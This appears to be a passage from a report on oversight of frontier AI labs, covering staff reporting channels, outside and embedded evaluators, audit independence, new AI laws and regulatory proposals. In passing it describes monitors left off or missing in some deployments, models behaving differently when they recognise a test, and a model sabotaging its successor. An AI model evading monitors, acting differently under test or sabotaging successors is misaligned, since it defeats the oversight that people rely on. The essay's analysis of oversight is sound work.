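Directors and trustees hear mostly from executives, so they may not learn what other staff know, such as that an engineer has switched off a monitor. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or by name. Staff can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. In March 2026, the company also published a process for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who are unsure and don't want to accuse a colleague.

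Anthropic promises to investigate every report promptly, protect the person who made it and update the board each quarter, including on reports it couldn't substantiate. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but the policy doesn't require it to tell the Trust or the public. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's exit agreements gave departing staff much less protection in 2024.

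Staff can report a misleading Risk Report only if they have seen the full version. Until July 2026, Anthropic was supposed to give it to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises the full version to at least 200 people and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. The company has good security reasons for this, and 200 readers may be enough, though who they are matters more than how many there are. If each independently had a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a serious omission, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If only 20 of them knew enough about the subject to notice, it would be about 18%.

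About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were sound.

### Reviewers who arrive after the decision

An outside reviewer of a Risk Report is meant to judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is strong and whether its redactions are justified, and then to recommend ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic may withhold passages from the reviewer only for legal reasons. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how the company treated them.

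Anthropic's rules on independence are fairly strict. Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' bosses may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their bosses also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants reviewers to have a reason to be candid, and would avoid, for example, a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it.

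The timing is a bigger weakness. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the executives have normally approved the report and any plans that depend on it, so the comments may come 37 days after the board receives that decision. Much of a model's time in the lead could pass before the comments appear. Anthropic says it will try to get reviews finished before the board and Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

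Because no model had officially crossed the threshold by August, the reviews so far have gone beyond what the policy requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several that METR did over the past year, including the May review of the section on automated research.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator working inside the company doesn't have to wait for a report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests have often come too late, on a finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, says a model can do serious harm earlier, while only employees are using it. The danger also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitors cover every place where the model runs, and testing the model alone reveals little about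 these procedures. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the July attack on Hugging Face supports its point about timing, since it happened well before public release, when such tests were usually done.

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Thirty-three days later, the company announced that a team from METR had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants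 six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. In return, the six evaluators can't share what they learn, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

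Most other outside evaluators have less freedom. Those on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators on the middle level see more and can publish without permission. In October, METR was the only organisation on the top level.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison makes Anthropic look worse. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow methods that took decades to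 develop.

A small team can find common problems by sampling, though Krell is right about rare ones. Suppose a company runs its models in 1,000 separate places and the evaluators check 60 at random. If 5% of the places have no working monitor, the evaluators have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one place lacks a working monitor, they have a 6% chance of finding it. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms were closer to this rare case, since they were an exception that nobody had thought to check. Evaluators would do better to start with a list of such exceptions than with a random sample.

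OpenAI promised a similar arrangement, and its outside assessors had produced their first work by November. Neither promise is permanent. METR knows that Anthropic's executives could decide not to renew its access, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave after a critical report.

### What happens when the company picks its auditor?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an outside auditor. Certain factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth about a dirty factory risked losing a customer.

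In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe working with the regulator to change this for some factories. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they randomly assigned each factory an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers remeasured pollution at some of the factories to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if they were accurate.

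Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because a favourable report had become harder to get.

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that chose strict or lenient auditors, because chance decided which factories got the new system. But the researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The engineers could also measure a chimney again, whereas nobody can re-measure an estimated 2% chance that a model will sabotage its successor. An evaluator can still check whether a monitor was running on a given day.

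METR is probably less tempted than a Gujarat auditor to please its client. It is a non-profit with a reputation to protect, and Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that depend financially on Anthropic. Still, Anthropic chose METR, and an evaluator can want access as much as money. AI companies could copy most of the Gujarat design without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign evaluators to companies for fixed terms. A second team could then repeat part of the first team's work.

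### What the laws require

Laws in the European Union, California and New York already require some of the work that AI companies used to do voluntarily. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, its term for large-scale dangers. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their strictest requirements only to large developers of frontier models.

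| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | AI Act duties from August 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Internal analysis | Identify and analyse systemic risks, and decide whether they are acceptable | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, including those from internal use; review it yearly | Publish and follow a similar framework |
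| Responsibilities | Assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risks, with enough resources for each | Describe the company's own governance arrangements | Describe the company's own governance arrangements |
| Forecasts | Estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk tier the company's models have reached | None | None |
| Reports | Framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A public report with each new model; regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents within 72 hours |
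| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European chapter comes closest to requiring long-term risk analysis. A company that has signed it must forecast when its models will reach the next tier of danger and explain its assumptions. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. The company must also give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. A rule like that could have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team when executives were refusing its requests for chips, although people could disagree about how much is "enough". Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the regulator that it meets the AI Act's mandatory duties in another way.

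SB 53 mostly protects work that a company has already promised to do. A large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop a test before a launch. The law also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, and gives them an anonymous way to report it inside the company.

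But developers write their own frameworks, so a company can reduce its risk of breaking one by promising less. A lawyer would sensibly advise against promising anything that engineers might not finish. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This lets the company keep ambitious goals in the policy and firm legal duties in the compliance framework, but a regulator who enforces only the compliance framework may be unable to hold the company to those goals.

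The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of about $1.3 billion a week, $1 million is less than eight minutes' revenue. The European maximum of 3% of revenue is more serious. It would be about $138 million based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, or 18 hours of revenue at the 2026 rate, and about $1 billion based on just the first nine months of 2026. If a state found that a company had lied about its safety work, the company could also lose customers and face lawsuits from investors, which may worry a newly listed company more than the fine.

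### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
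- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The fourth layer would let risk staff report directly to the board, as chief risk officers at large American banks already do.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't create a common auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did under the old system. The text concentrates on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats and models that break into other systems, and a company could keep every promise in it without forecasting anything. The signatories did accept that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

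### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei asked for such a law on November 30. One company that goes back on its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public, he argues, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His outline has five principles and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set them out in detail:

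1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators.
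4. A much more capable model could not help to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could block a model that passed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle aims at *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. A fixed wait between generations slows this process proportionally more as building gets faster. If one generation takes 180 days to build, a 60-day wait makes the cycle a third longer. If AI cut the building time to 20 days, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. A company that used each model to build the next could complete at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, however fast the models became. Human researchers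 would have at least the length of the wait to study each model.

The wait applies only after a large jump in capability, so a company could avoid it by making ten small improvements and comparing each model only with the one just before it. A law could prevent this by requiring that each new model be compared with the last one that went through a wait. Amodei's fifth principle is less developed, because he leaves the thresholds to an agency and suggests no numbers.

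Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait he wants the law to require. That fits his argument, since a company that waits alone falls behind. He would also keep companies liable for damage they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule, and would let American states pass laws stricter than the federal one.

Among the critics, Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Ro Khanna, also in Congress, had already called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), a report on reactions to the September essay. Mowshowitz questions the plan's assumption that competent work and moderate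 caution can make the risk acceptable. If that assumption is wrong, a model could pass every test in the law and still be too dangerous.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies to write the rules and keep out smaller ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Limiting the law to frontier companies partly addresses this second concern, but a start-up would face the full cost of compliance just as it caught up with Anthropic. Anthropic would gain commercially from a law that slowed its rivals as much as Anthropic has slowed itself. That is a reason to examine the law's details closely, but every rule that protects careful companies from careless ones gives the careful ones a similar advantage.

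Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. Amodei's answer is to block China's remote access to data centres and exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to the country, so that American companies can go more slowly. His plan depends on the government enforcing two difficult policies at once.

Companies could try to agree on a pace of development without a law, but *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats the agreements themselves as a legal risk. Rivals who agree to hold back products invite scrutiny under competition law, whatever their reasons. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

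### OpenAI's shared thresholds

A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could change as safeguards and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, it would mostly have to show that it could still monitor its model reliably, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

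OpenAI cites its September pause to argue for common standards. The pause weakened its position against competitors, and OpenAI paused without knowing whether other developers were taking similar care.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability with *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/8 every time has a perplexity of 8. If the probabilities vary, perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean, so probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 give a perplexity of 4, because √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and it changes smoothly as models improve, so a company can forecast it better than a sudden new skill.

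Perplexity alone is a poor basis for a rule. Models divide text into pieces of different lengths, and longer pieces are harder to guess, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. According to InfoCom, Jakub Pachocki, whose November 22 essay the proposal builds on, accepts that comparing laboratories is difficult and that perplexity misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous without changing its score. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

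OpenAI also does not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the demand for proof of safeguards, which would be a real limit if someone other than the developer judged the proof. If each developer judges its own proof, the proposal adds little to the safety frameworks that companies already have and can rewrite.

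### When analysis becomes paperwork

A legal duty can also make analysis worse. Once a regulator requires a forecast, the company may have lawyers write it, and they will prefer one that nobody can prove wrong. A forecast of "between one and eight years" might satisfy the European Code if the company explained its assumptions, but it wouldn't tell an engineer when to start building a safeguard. Staff may also stop writing down their worries, because a memo that warns of a danger can be used as evidence in court after an accident. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives every developer's lawyers a reason to consider this risk.

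Gujarat's old audit system is good evidence that a legal duty can produce little more than paperwork. The law required audits, the factories paid for them and the regulator received the reports, many of which were false. In a later experiment, all the factories had the same duty to audit, but for half of them the auditors didn't depend on the factory and somebody checked their work. The reports for that half became far more accurate. The old system produced paperwork because the duty was badly designed, at least for something that engineers could measure.

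A fixed rule can also get the details wrong, though the evidence for this is weaker. Anthropic's three-month testing schedule left too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic could relax the schedule by changing its own policy, but a company that finds the same fault in a law has to persuade a legislature to change it. Laws are therefore better suited to duties that won't go out of date quickly, such as reporting incidents, protecting staff who raise concerns and giving evaluators access, than to the details of a test.

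Regulators could discourage empty forecasts by scoring them. Each year, a company would give the probability that its models will cross certain thresholds within 12 and 24 months, and the regulator would later publish how those probabilities compared with what happened. A company that always gave 50% would get a mediocre score. Evaluators inside the company could also ask a few engineers whether they had seen the latest forecast and what they had changed because of it.
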